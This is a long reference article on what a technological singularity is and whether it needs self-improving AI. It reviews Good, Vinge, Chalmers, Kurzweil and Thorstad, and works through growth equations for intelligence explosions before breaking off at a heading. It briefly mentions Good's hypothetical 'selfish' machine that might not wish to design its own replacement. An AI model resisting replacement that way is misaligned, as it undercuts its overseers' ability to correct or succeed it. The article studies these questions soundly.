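# What counts as a technological singularity, and whether it requires self-improving AI

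## What Good, Vinge and later writers mean by a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress faster than people can follow. Two writers did most to shape the idea. I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than any person would design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. The term's meaning has since moved far from both texts, and in 2026 the heads of several AI companies declared that the singularity had begun.

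Good's argument requires a machine that can design another machine. It does not require a program that rewrites its own code, which is what many people picture when they hear the word "singularity". Vinge listed four routes to a singularity, three of which involve human beings. That leaves room for some odd candidates, such as a laboratory, a crowd of volunteer programmers or a whole civilisation. The fair way to judge them is to set the criteria first, based on what Good, Vinge and later writers wrote.

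### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" was used in this context before either text. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the accompanying changes in human life. He wrote that these changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

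The remark is one sentence in a long obituary, and Ulam gives no argument for it and mentions no thinking machines. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science and turn to something else. In that context, the remark is about a civilisation changing past recognition, from whatever cause. It does not claim a mathematical singularity, which is a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

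Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted the remark and added that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect. Von Neumann's own writing supports this reading, in which a singularity does not require superhuman intelligence. His 1955 *Fortune* essay, *Can We Survive Technology*, was about ordinary industrial technology outgrowing the planet. Industry had always had new territory to expand into since the mid-eighteenth century, but it was now running out of room.

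### Good's argument, step by step

Good worked on the idea for several years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The version everyone quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs like this:

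1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

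Separately, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Given the definition, the second and third steps are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth. Good did not explain why a machine that designs better than people do should also be able to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people designed the first such machine. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that people can design. The first machine is itself something that people designed, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and similar reasoning applies to its successor.

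None of the five steps involves a machine modifying itself. Good expected that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines", meaning that machines would design their successors. Popular accounts blur the distinction between designing a successor and modifying oneself. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, for example, introduces Good's passage as a warning about machines that boost their own intelligence, directly after a sentence on machines reprogramming their own code.

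Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, considered a machine that changes itself, but as a fallback. He imagined people educating a machine, teaching it how it works and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. A "selfish" machine might not wish to replace itself, in which case Good suggested that people could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

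In a passage of the same essay that writers on the singularity seldom mention, Good considered that machines might turn out to have a ceiling. The main hope of "explosive" development in the sciences and arts would then lie with specially bred men and women. He thought the ceiling unlikely, and added that if it did exist, it might last only until those bred geniuses attacked the problem. He therefore allowed for an explosion of science without an ultraintelligent machine. But by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever moved before, and he did not suggest that the bred geniuses would breed greater ones. A single large jump in ability could fit that description without starting a chain of further improvements.

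Good's 1965 argument also does not establish how quickly an intelligence explosion would happen, though he clearly expected it to be fast (in 1962 he wrote of medicine making giant strides every month). The time one pass through an improvement loop takes is its generation time. If each machine were better than the last but the generation time doubled with each pass, every step of Good's argument would still hold, and human scientists could watch the explosion unfold over centuries.

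### Vinge's four routes

The explicit claim about speed is Vinge's. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list that Vinge kept of his own writings, gives a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print. The full statement came ten years later, at a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored. There Vinge named four ways in which technology might create greater-than-human intelligence:

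- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers grow so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biology finds ways to improve the human intellect.

The first three depend on better hardware, and from the steady trend in hardware Vinge drew a date: he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. (Late 2026 is still inside the window.)

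Vinge argued by analogy that progress would speed up. Natural selection tests a change by whether it survives in the real world, and animals often adapt no faster than that. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap between themselves and people similar to the one between people and animals. Vinge saw no reason why the faster progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", so that each generation would take less time to create than the last. He did not prove this, since the argument rests on an analogy and the absence of reasons to the contrary.

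For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He took this picture from Gunther Stent's 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age*, which predicted an end to progress. In Vinge's scenario, engineers fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, so its performance levels off in the early 2000s. Nothing ever wakes up, but people have some very powerful machines, and the period would probably look like a golden age.

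In that second passage, however, Vinge calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity. The essay therefore gives two accounts of that essence, superhuman minds and a runaway, and he never reconciles them. He probably saw no need to, since he expected them to arrive together. But either could occur without the other, since a superhuman mind might be unable to build a better one, and an improvement loop might accelerate without anything in it surpassing people.

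Vinge thought the routes through people very likely easier than AI alone, because in human beings evolution has already solved the hardest development problems. He called this approach intelligence amplification. His suggested projects included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and office networks that would make a team more effective than its members, which he proposed to regard as a "combination organism". The internet was moving fastest of all and might, he wrote, bring about the singularity before anything else did. (The version he published that winter in the *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity* (1993), lacks this forecast.)

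Vinge is imprecise about how much intelligence would count as superhuman. He remarks that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, superhuman intelligence already existed in 1993, which he clearly did not believe. He more usefully distinguishes weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He suggests that a dog's mind, if sped up, might live through a thousand years of dog life without having one human insight.

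### Chalmers's version

Good and Vinge both said they were speculating. Chalmers restated the argument as separate premises, so that an opponent could deny them one at a time. He distinguishes three grades of machine intelligence. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's ultraintelligent machine seems to fall between AI+ and AI++. Chalmers argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, barring "defeaters", his term for disasters, lack of interest, or deliberate prevention.

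The move from AI to AI+ depends on an "extendible method", a way of making intelligent systems that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent ones. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce greater intelligence. Similarly, beyond some point, improving a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain makes the copy more faithful but not more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible.

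The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount. Chalmers argues that each system then creates a successor that exceeds it by at least that amount, and that enough of these steps lead to AI++. The argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He notes that the thesis could fail if there is an upper limit to intelligence, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. Suppose a 10 percent gain yields 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, but there is no explosion, because intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the starting point. Chalmers replies that the thesis need not hold for all systems or without limit. It would be enough for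 it to hold for one family of designs over perhaps a hundred steps.

Here too, the argument for speed needs a further premise, which Chalmers gives as the claim that AI+ systems will probably run on hardware much faster than brains. He separates this "speed explosion" from the intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. If both continued without limit, and each generation took half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into a few years. This would be a mathematical singularity, though Chalmers notes that physics almost certainly rules it out.

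Three of Chalmers's refinements matter for candidates other than AI. First, the chain could in principle start below human level, if a less intelligent system could improve itself or design better ones, though he finds human beings the clearest example of anything with that power. Second, the chain does not require intelligence to be a single measurable thing, only a capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming skill, and other capacities that rise with it. If scientific skill does not rise with programming skill, an explosion in programming leaves science where it was. Third, he counts people with brain implants, or with minds that technology has sufficiently extended, as possible AI+, though he suspects that anything with a biological core would be at best the first stage of an explosion. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later answer to critics, describes each generation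 of "intelligent systems" creating more intelligent ones, whereas the earlier paper had begun with "machines".

### Kurzweil's curves and Yudkowsky's three schools

The best-known popular account, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is different. He argues that technological advances speed up further advances, so progress accelerates along smooth exponential curves that anyone can extend into the future. The discussion site LessWrong lists transistors per chip (Moore's law), gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans among the kind of examples he uses, and gives 2045 as his date for the singularity.

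Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, objected to treating such accounts as one idea. In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, he sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. Kurzweil's accelerating change school claims, in its strong form, that people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky assigned to Vinge, holds that the future after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what such a mind would do requires being at least as smart. The intelligence explosion school, Good's and Yudkowsky's own, holds that each improvement in intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction.

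The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims mostly contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives a persuasive example. Anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to say what 2099 will be like is predicting what the event horizon school says nobody can predict. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after the thing that sets the pace has changed. Evidence for one school may therefore not support another. A century of smooth growth curves supports Kurzweil's view but is little help in judging whether a chain reaction is coming.

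Yudkowsky's division into three schools slightly oversimplifies Vinge, whose essay describes a runaway as well as a prediction horizon. The term also has meanings outside the three schools. In the late 1990s Anders Sandberg, a writer on human enhancement, listed a different set of three: a transcension, in which people become something more than human; a prediction horizon; and an inflexion point, where progress begins to slow after the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Under that last meaning, every technology that matures has a singularity. Yudkowsky dismissed it as a definition with no argument attached.

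### Three tests

Set side by side, these accounts disagree less about the ingredients than about which are essential.

| Account | Superhuman minds | Gains that speed up further gains | Failure of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reports | Not mentioned | Acceleration, with no mechanism given | Implied: human affairs could not continue as known |
| Good | Required | A chain of better machines, with no timing | One passing phrase |
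| Vinge | Required | Required | Required |
| Chalmers, core sense | Required | A chain; speed needs an extra premise | Only in a looser sense of the word |
| Kurzweil, as Yudkowsky describes him | A milestone on the curve | Technology feeds on itself | Denied |

Each column yields a test. Neither Good nor Vinge listed these three tests, and the division and order are this reference's own. The order follows Vinge's essay, in which superhuman minds cause the runaway, which then makes forecasts fail.

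A system passes the superhuman test if it far surpasses the ablest people across intellectual work in general. The test comes nearly word for word from Good's definition, and a chess program fails it however well it plays. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set the bar higher, at systems whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole. No merely human group could meet that standard, which would settle half the question by definition. Good's definition uses the ablest individual as the standard, so an organisation could in principle pass, though knowing more than any one member is still far from outthinking the ablest person at everything. Speed alone is a borderline case. Vinge counts a fast human-like mind as weakly superhuman, while Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone is no increase in intelligence.

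A system passes the runaway test if its own gains make its next gains come faster, without needing ever more input from outside. The idea of a chain of gains comes from Good, and the idea of a shrinking time between generations comes from Vinge. The condition about outside input is needed because almost anything accelerates if someone keeps adding to it. A system can still pass if it needs a steady supply, since every machine needs electricity and every organism needs food, but it fails if its acceleration would stop once the outside supply stopped growing.

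It therefore matters who counts as part of the system. Under the superhuman test, people can be part of it, as users are in Vinge's networks. The runaway test is stricter, and counts people as part of the system only if the system's gains produce them. Suppose a firm uses the money from its inventions to hire more inventors. They count as outside input, because their parents and schools produced them and the firm has only drawn them away from other work. If the firm's inventions made its existing staff more able, that gain would be its own. A population does produce its own people when better farming feeds more children, who grow up and improve farming again. By the same rule, computers count as part of the system if it designs and builds them, but not if its investors keep buying them.

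Under the prediction test, a singularity occurs when the models people use to forecast human affairs stop working. The test is based on Vinge's claim that the singularity is where "our models must be discarded", and it has some support in Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine to transform society "in an unimaginable way". Requiring total unpredictability would be too strict, and Vinge himself did not hold to it. A few pages later he predicts that strongly superhuman minds will communicate at very high bandwidth and be able to copy and merge parts of themselves. Yudkowsky illustrates the limit on prediction with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you must play at its level, but a weak player can still predict that it will win. The test requires a general breakdown in working models of things like wages, populations and elections, so one missed recession would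 not count.

Unpredictability is also the least reliable of the three tests. Forecasts can fail because the world has changed or because the forecasters were poor, and von Neumann's remark suggests that ordinary technology might be enough to make them fail. A system that passed only this test would cause a great upheaval, but it would not be what Good or Vinge had in mind.

### Four things called self-improvement

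"Self-improving" covers at least four processes, and a good deal of argument about whether a singularity needs self-improving AI comes from sliding between them.

A system may alter itself, as Good's selfish machine does when it grows larger, or as a program would if it rewrote its own code. Chalmers cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical "Gödel machine" as an example of a self-improving system below human level, and notes that nobody had implemented it by 2010.

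Instead of altering itself, a system may build a successor and stay as it was. Good's 1965 argument and Chalmers's chain both involve this process. The term "recursive self-improvement", meaning a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, usually covers both self-alteration and building successors. The difference still matters for motives, as Good saw, because a machine that designs a better one may be designing its own replacement.

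A system may also improve the tools its makers use. Engineers with better design software produce a better computer, which runs better design software. Vinge's intelligence amplification works this way, and in 1993 he could already point to programs that had taken over most of the low-level drudgery in algebra and engineering drawing. In every cycle, people have to understand the new tool, think of something to do with it and agree to do it, so the generation time cannot fall much below the time those steps take.

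Finally, AI systems may multiply. Chalmers uses "population explosion" for rapid growth in the number of AI systems that do AI research, an effect that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, discussed in 1985. The new systems need not be cleverer than the earlier ones. Whether a million of them working together amount to one superhuman mind is much the same puzzle as whether a million people do. Good thought that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they were several machines or one would be a matter of definition.

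Any of the four could pass the runaway test in principle, but none passes it automatically. Self-alteration and successors can run into the diminishing returns Chalmers describes. Multiplication needs hardware, and if other people must pay for every new machine, they are partly responsible for the acceleration. Better tools for the makers have the most difficulty passing, because the makers are people and better software does not by itself produce more of them.

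## The mathematics of runaway growth

Whether a loop passes the runaway test depends on how strongly each gain feeds the next, and one short equation covers the main cases. Let A stand for whatever the loop improves, such as the speed of a computer or the efficiency of a program. Economists commonly write its rate of change as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The left side is how fast A is rising. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent r sets how much the pace depends on A's current size. When r is 0, A gains the same amount every year, whatever its size. When r is 1, doubling A doubles its yearly gain, as with money at a fixed rate of interest. When r is 2, doubling A quadruples its yearly gain. In every row of this table, A starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 0.1 a year.

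| r | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 19 | Year 50 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 6 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 12 | Never |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 148 | Never |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 400 | – | Year 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | – | – | Year 10 |

Five years in, the rows are so close that anyone with rough measurements could take one for another.

If the exponent is above 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date because each doubling takes less time than the last. With r at 2, A takes five years to go from 1 to 2. Its percentage growth rate has then doubled, so going from 2 to 4 takes two and a half years, and the next doubling takes fifteen months. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, never exceeds ten years, so A doubles infinitely many times before year 10. With r at 1.01, each doubling takes only about 0.7 percent less time than the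 one before, but A still reaches infinity, in year 1000. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) found that the date gets later and later as the exponent falls towards 1, but there is still a date as long as the exponent stays above 1. At exactly 1, every doubling takes just under seven years and A never reaches infinity. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

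A system passes the runaway test if its own gains keep shortening its doubling time while every outside input is held steady. In the equation, this happens when r is above 1. A system with r between 0 and 1 adds more each year than it did the year before, but it fails the test because its percentage growth falls towards zero.

Growth can count as a singularity without any real quantity becoming infinite. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models believes one would. The usual view is that a curve that goes to infinity might fit for a while, as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that later levels off. Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), reserves the term "intelligence singularity" for the infinite case.

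### Research that produces its own researchers

The power law gives no reason for r to have one value rather than another. For research, the usual starting point is an equation from the economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models had implied that a larger research effort should make an economy grow faster, and the record of the industrial countries did not bear them out. In Ord's notation, Jones's equation is

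$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for people who do research at the same time repeating one another's work and getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first.

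With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows in percentage terms. Growth continues in Jones's model only because the number of researchers keeps growing. If that number grows by n percent a year, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/β percent a year. Jones wrote in a later paper that the growth in researchers ultimately comes from population growth. This fails the runaway test unless technology itself causes the population growth, a possibility the economist Michael Kremer modelled for human prehistory and history.

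The result changes when the output of research is more research labour. Suppose that AI programs can do research as well as people. Let C be the computing power available to run them and let A be their efficiency, meaning how much research work they do per unit of computing. The amount of research labour is then C times A, and substituting this for L gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

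If C stays constant, this is the power law again, with r equal to 1 + λ − β. The loop runs away if λ is larger than β, even with both drags present. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, and growth accelerates if the extra workers speed up research more than the harder ideas slow it down. In an invented example with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.3, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last. If β is 0.7 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15 percent longer.

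The runaway test requires a constant C, since buying more computers would be outside input. But holding C constant may make the loop look stronger than it is, because the equation treats computing only as a way to run AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper, describes the same feedback and points out that research also needs computing for experiments and data for training, so a shortage of either could slow the loop.

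Ord adds that because A measures efficiency, the model describes a labour explosion, in which the number of workers soars but none of them needs to become more intelligent. Such a loop could pass the runaway test and still leave open whether it passes the superhuman test.

### Growth without a final date

In the power law, anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Many readers of these models have taken the link for a general truth, but Ord shows that it comes from the choice of equation. He replaces the power with an arbitrary function, so that dA/dt = f(A), and works out when the curve reaches infinity. The time needed to climb a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed at that height. Adding up the steps from the starting level to infinity gives

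$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{f(A)}\, dA$$

If this total is finite, the curve reaches infinity at that date, and Ord calls the growth singular. (The speed must also stay above zero all the way up, or the climb stalls.)

Now let f(A) be A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises as A does, so the growth is super-exponential. But the rate rises so slowly that the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n as long as the first. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. Starting from 10, A still passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and a hundred billion billion after three. Moravec arrived at almost the same function in 2003, and found that squaring the logarithm was enough to make A infinite in a finite time.

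Such an equation could describe a real research community if colleagues helped one another a little, so that each researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ord notes that Kurzweil, the writer the public most associates with the singularity, preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Kurzweil therefore thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. Among smooth equations, this kind of growth occupies a narrow range, and a slight drag on growth would move a system out of it.

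### Why the length of the loop matters

The strip becomes much wider once the model has improvement coming in steps. A smooth equation assumes that each gain feeds back instantly, but in practice someone has to design the next chip or train the next program before it can help with the one after. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is how long the sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone.

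Suppose every loop takes a month. Only finitely many loops can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however much each loop multiplies it. If A grew by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third, and so on, its growth would be super-exponential and would pass the runaway test, but A would never reach infinity.

For singular growth the loops themselves must get shorter. Writing Tₙ for the generation time of the nth loop and ΔAₙ for what that loop adds, Ord proves what he calls the Singularity Theorem: A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

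$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite.}$$

A singularity requires infinitely many loops to fit into a finite time and their gains to add up without limit. If the generation times run 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, there is no singularity even if every loop multiplies A by 2^A, because the times add up to infinity. If the times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity even if the nth loop adds only 1/n. Chalmers's example of gains that fall from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on fails the second condition, because the total gain stays bounded even if infinitely many machines appear in a finite time.

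Singular growth therefore comes almost entirely from shortening the time between generations, and hardly at all from making each improvement larger. It is also very unlikely in practice, since nobody expects generation times to approach zero. Super-exponential growth that never reaches infinity in finite time becomes the normal case, though it looked like a curiosity in the smooth equations.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

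Ord illustrates the theorem with an idea from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI programs take over designing them. The first doubling after that takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the speed becomes infinite four years after the AI programs take over.

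If no loop can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a chip, the first four doublings take the same time as before, and every later one takes three months.

| Year | Doubling every two years | Each doubling takes half as long | The same, but never under three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | Infinite | 32 |
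| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
| 10 | 32 | – | 537 million |

The floor removes the singularity but still leaves a sixteenfold increase every year. The system passes the runaway test for a little under four years, then stops passing just as its growth rate reaches its highest level. The test therefore has to apply to a period of time, and a system that has stopped accelerating may still be growing at the rate it reached while accelerating.

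Solomonoff's own model assumes steady yearly spending on artificial computer scientists, who add to the human ones, and a price of computing that falls faster as the combined community grows. Once the machines dominate, his equations reduce to the power law with r = 2. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, the model reaches infinity in under 5 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21.5, so even very large spending cuts delay it only moderately. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years very likely.

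Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how little is needed for growth to reach infinity in a finite time. In one version, each computer's power rises in proportion to the world's knowledge, and computers help to produce more knowledge at a rate proportional to that power. The result is ordinary exponential growth. If the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and the curve reaches infinity, though either effect alone would give only exponential growth. He also modelled a handover in which people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. In that model, growth looks exponential until shortly before the singularity.

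### What A measures, and where it stops

All of this assumes that A is a number with a sensible scale, but intelligence has no agreed scale. In chess, for example, programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate, which looks like linear progress. But the rating is a logarithm of strength, if a player twice as strong is defined as having twice the odds of winning. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. A curve can also be super-exponential on one scale and not on another, so the runaway test can give different answers for the same events. Anyone applying the test has to first name the measure and justify it. Generation time avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the scale chosen for A.

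Whether growth is singular depends less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Ord finds an exception where one measure has no upper limit and the other has a maximum. Suppose engineers measure a system by the average number of tasks between failures. As its success rate climbs from 90 percent to 99 and then 99.9, that number rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the success rate ever reaches 100 percent, the number is infinite. A graph of tasks between failures would then show a singularity, while a graph of the success rate would show only that the system had become perfectly reliable at one kind of task, and it might be no cleverer than before. The same caution applies to the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, uses to track the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability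 on the kinds of task in the test.

A real process also runs into limits. Some improvement loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips. Others, such as adjusting the software around an AI model, take seconds, but they change so little of the system that Ord expects them to stop producing gains quickly if nothing else changes. He thinks the generation time would probably fall to some minimum and stay there. If each loop still multiplied A by the same factor, A would grow exponentially but slowly while people do the research, then super-exponentially as AI takes over and the loop shortens, then exponentially at a much faster rate once the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally level off.

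The plateau could be far below the limits of intelligence. The hardware, the type of algorithm, the training data or flaws in the AI that started the process could each impose a lower limit. An intelligence explosion that stalled early might never produce an ultraintelligent machine.

### Thorstad's objection

A diagram of a feedback loop is not evidence that r is above 1 in any real system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper of October 2026, observes that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". The philosopher David Thorstad based the most developed objection to the singularity hypothesis on this gap, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He describes the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary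 claim and argues that its defenders have not supplied the correspondingly strong evidence it requires.

He also gives positive reasons for doubt. Ideas get harder to find because of the nature of the problems, so machines would face the same difficulty. A single slow component can also limit a whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth does not change, the process is only ten times faster. Resources and the laws of physics also limit growth. And intelligence seems to improve much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

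Thorstad then examines the evidence defenders give. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by noting that a modest difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), modeled a system's rate of improvement as the design effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty is inversely proportional to it, the result is the power law with r = 2. Bostrom argued that difficulty would fall because computers had kept doubling in capacity under roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort had in fact grown enormously, so the history of chips suggests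 rising difficulty. He seems clearly right on both points.

The most common reply is that diminishing returns do not prevent runaway growth. In the discussion of Riley Harris's summary of the paper, one commenter pointed out that standard growth models still produce hyperbolic growth when ideas get harder to find, provided AI can replace human labour and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. In these models the whole economy builds its own computers, so C grows along with A, and λ need not be larger than β. Another participant answered that the paper never treated diminishing returns as decisive, only as one reason to demand a strong argument. Both are correct, and a measurement would settle the matter, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, of September 2026, still lists estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as future work for its model with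 economic feedback.

Other replies address particular reasons. Thorstad argues that intelligence lags behind hardware, partly on the evidence that exponentially more computing has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. Ord's remark about logarithms answers that evidence, but not the similar findings for weather forecasts or oil reservoirs. On bottlenecks, a commenter under Harris's summary argued that the inputs to AI can replace one another, since a lab short of data can use computing to generate some or look for algorithms that need less. This only weakens the objection, because substitution can't remove some delays, such as the time it takes to build a factory.

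*Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, responds directly to such critics by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. They also offer a growth model, which assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the computing available to them, after allowing for gains in efficiency. A reader challenged this assumption on the grounds that copies of one program are not like different people. The co-author suggested that a company might do better with more copies of a talented engineer than with ever weaker recruits. The reader replied that the copies would all share the same blind spots.

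Which side of that dispute is right could determine the outcome. If the effective number of researchers rises only as some power γ of their combined computing and efficiency, the exponent becomes 1 + γλ − β. With the earlier figures of λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, it falls below 1 when γ is less than 0.6. Solomonoff, however, thought that enlarging one machine would raise its scientific output more than proportionally, because its parts could communicate far better than two people can.

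Thorstad also insists that the acceleration be sustained. In a thread on Nicholas Kruus's summary, a reader asked why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough if machines surpassed people in that time. The answer was that a short burst would resemble the growth of the human population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. Whether that is right depends on how far each loop goes. In the example with the three-month floor, acceleration ends after less than four years at only 16 times the starting speed, and nearly all the growth comes later.

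Measurement may not settle the argument soon either. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, so no finite run of data can prove it or rule it out without assumptions about the rest. As Thorstad says, this weakens the case of defenders who extrapolate from a decade of fast growth, and it equally limits what critics can conclude from a slow one. The runaway test is more modest and easier to check, because observers could see doubling times fall over several loops as it happened.

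### People, firms and machines in the same equation

In these equations, L can be the number of scientists in a country, employees of a firm or copies of a program. In each case, the loop accelerates if its gains add to L faster than the remaining problems get harder. The cases differ in practice in where L comes from and how long a loop takes. A country can raise its own scientists, but this takes decades. A firm can hire quickly, but its recruits count as outside input. A program can copy itself if it has computers to run on.

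Vinge's description doesn't mention infinity either. Even if the time between generations cannot fall below some minimum, growth can fit his "still-shorter time scale" for several years. Progress could also become very rapid without a runaway. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research would produce a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect something similar for technology in general. They expect a century's progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if AI never speeds up its own improvement. That would fail the runaway test, but it might well invalidate the forecasts on which the prediction test depends.

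## Human population, economic output and research

Human civilisation is the largest system in which gains might lead to further gains, and it existed for thousands of years without computers. A larger population has more ideas, some of those ideas produce more food, and more food supports a larger population. Under the runaway test, the extra people count as part of the system because its own gains produced them. Of all human-driven processes, this loop is the most likely to have passed that test.

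### The doomsday equation

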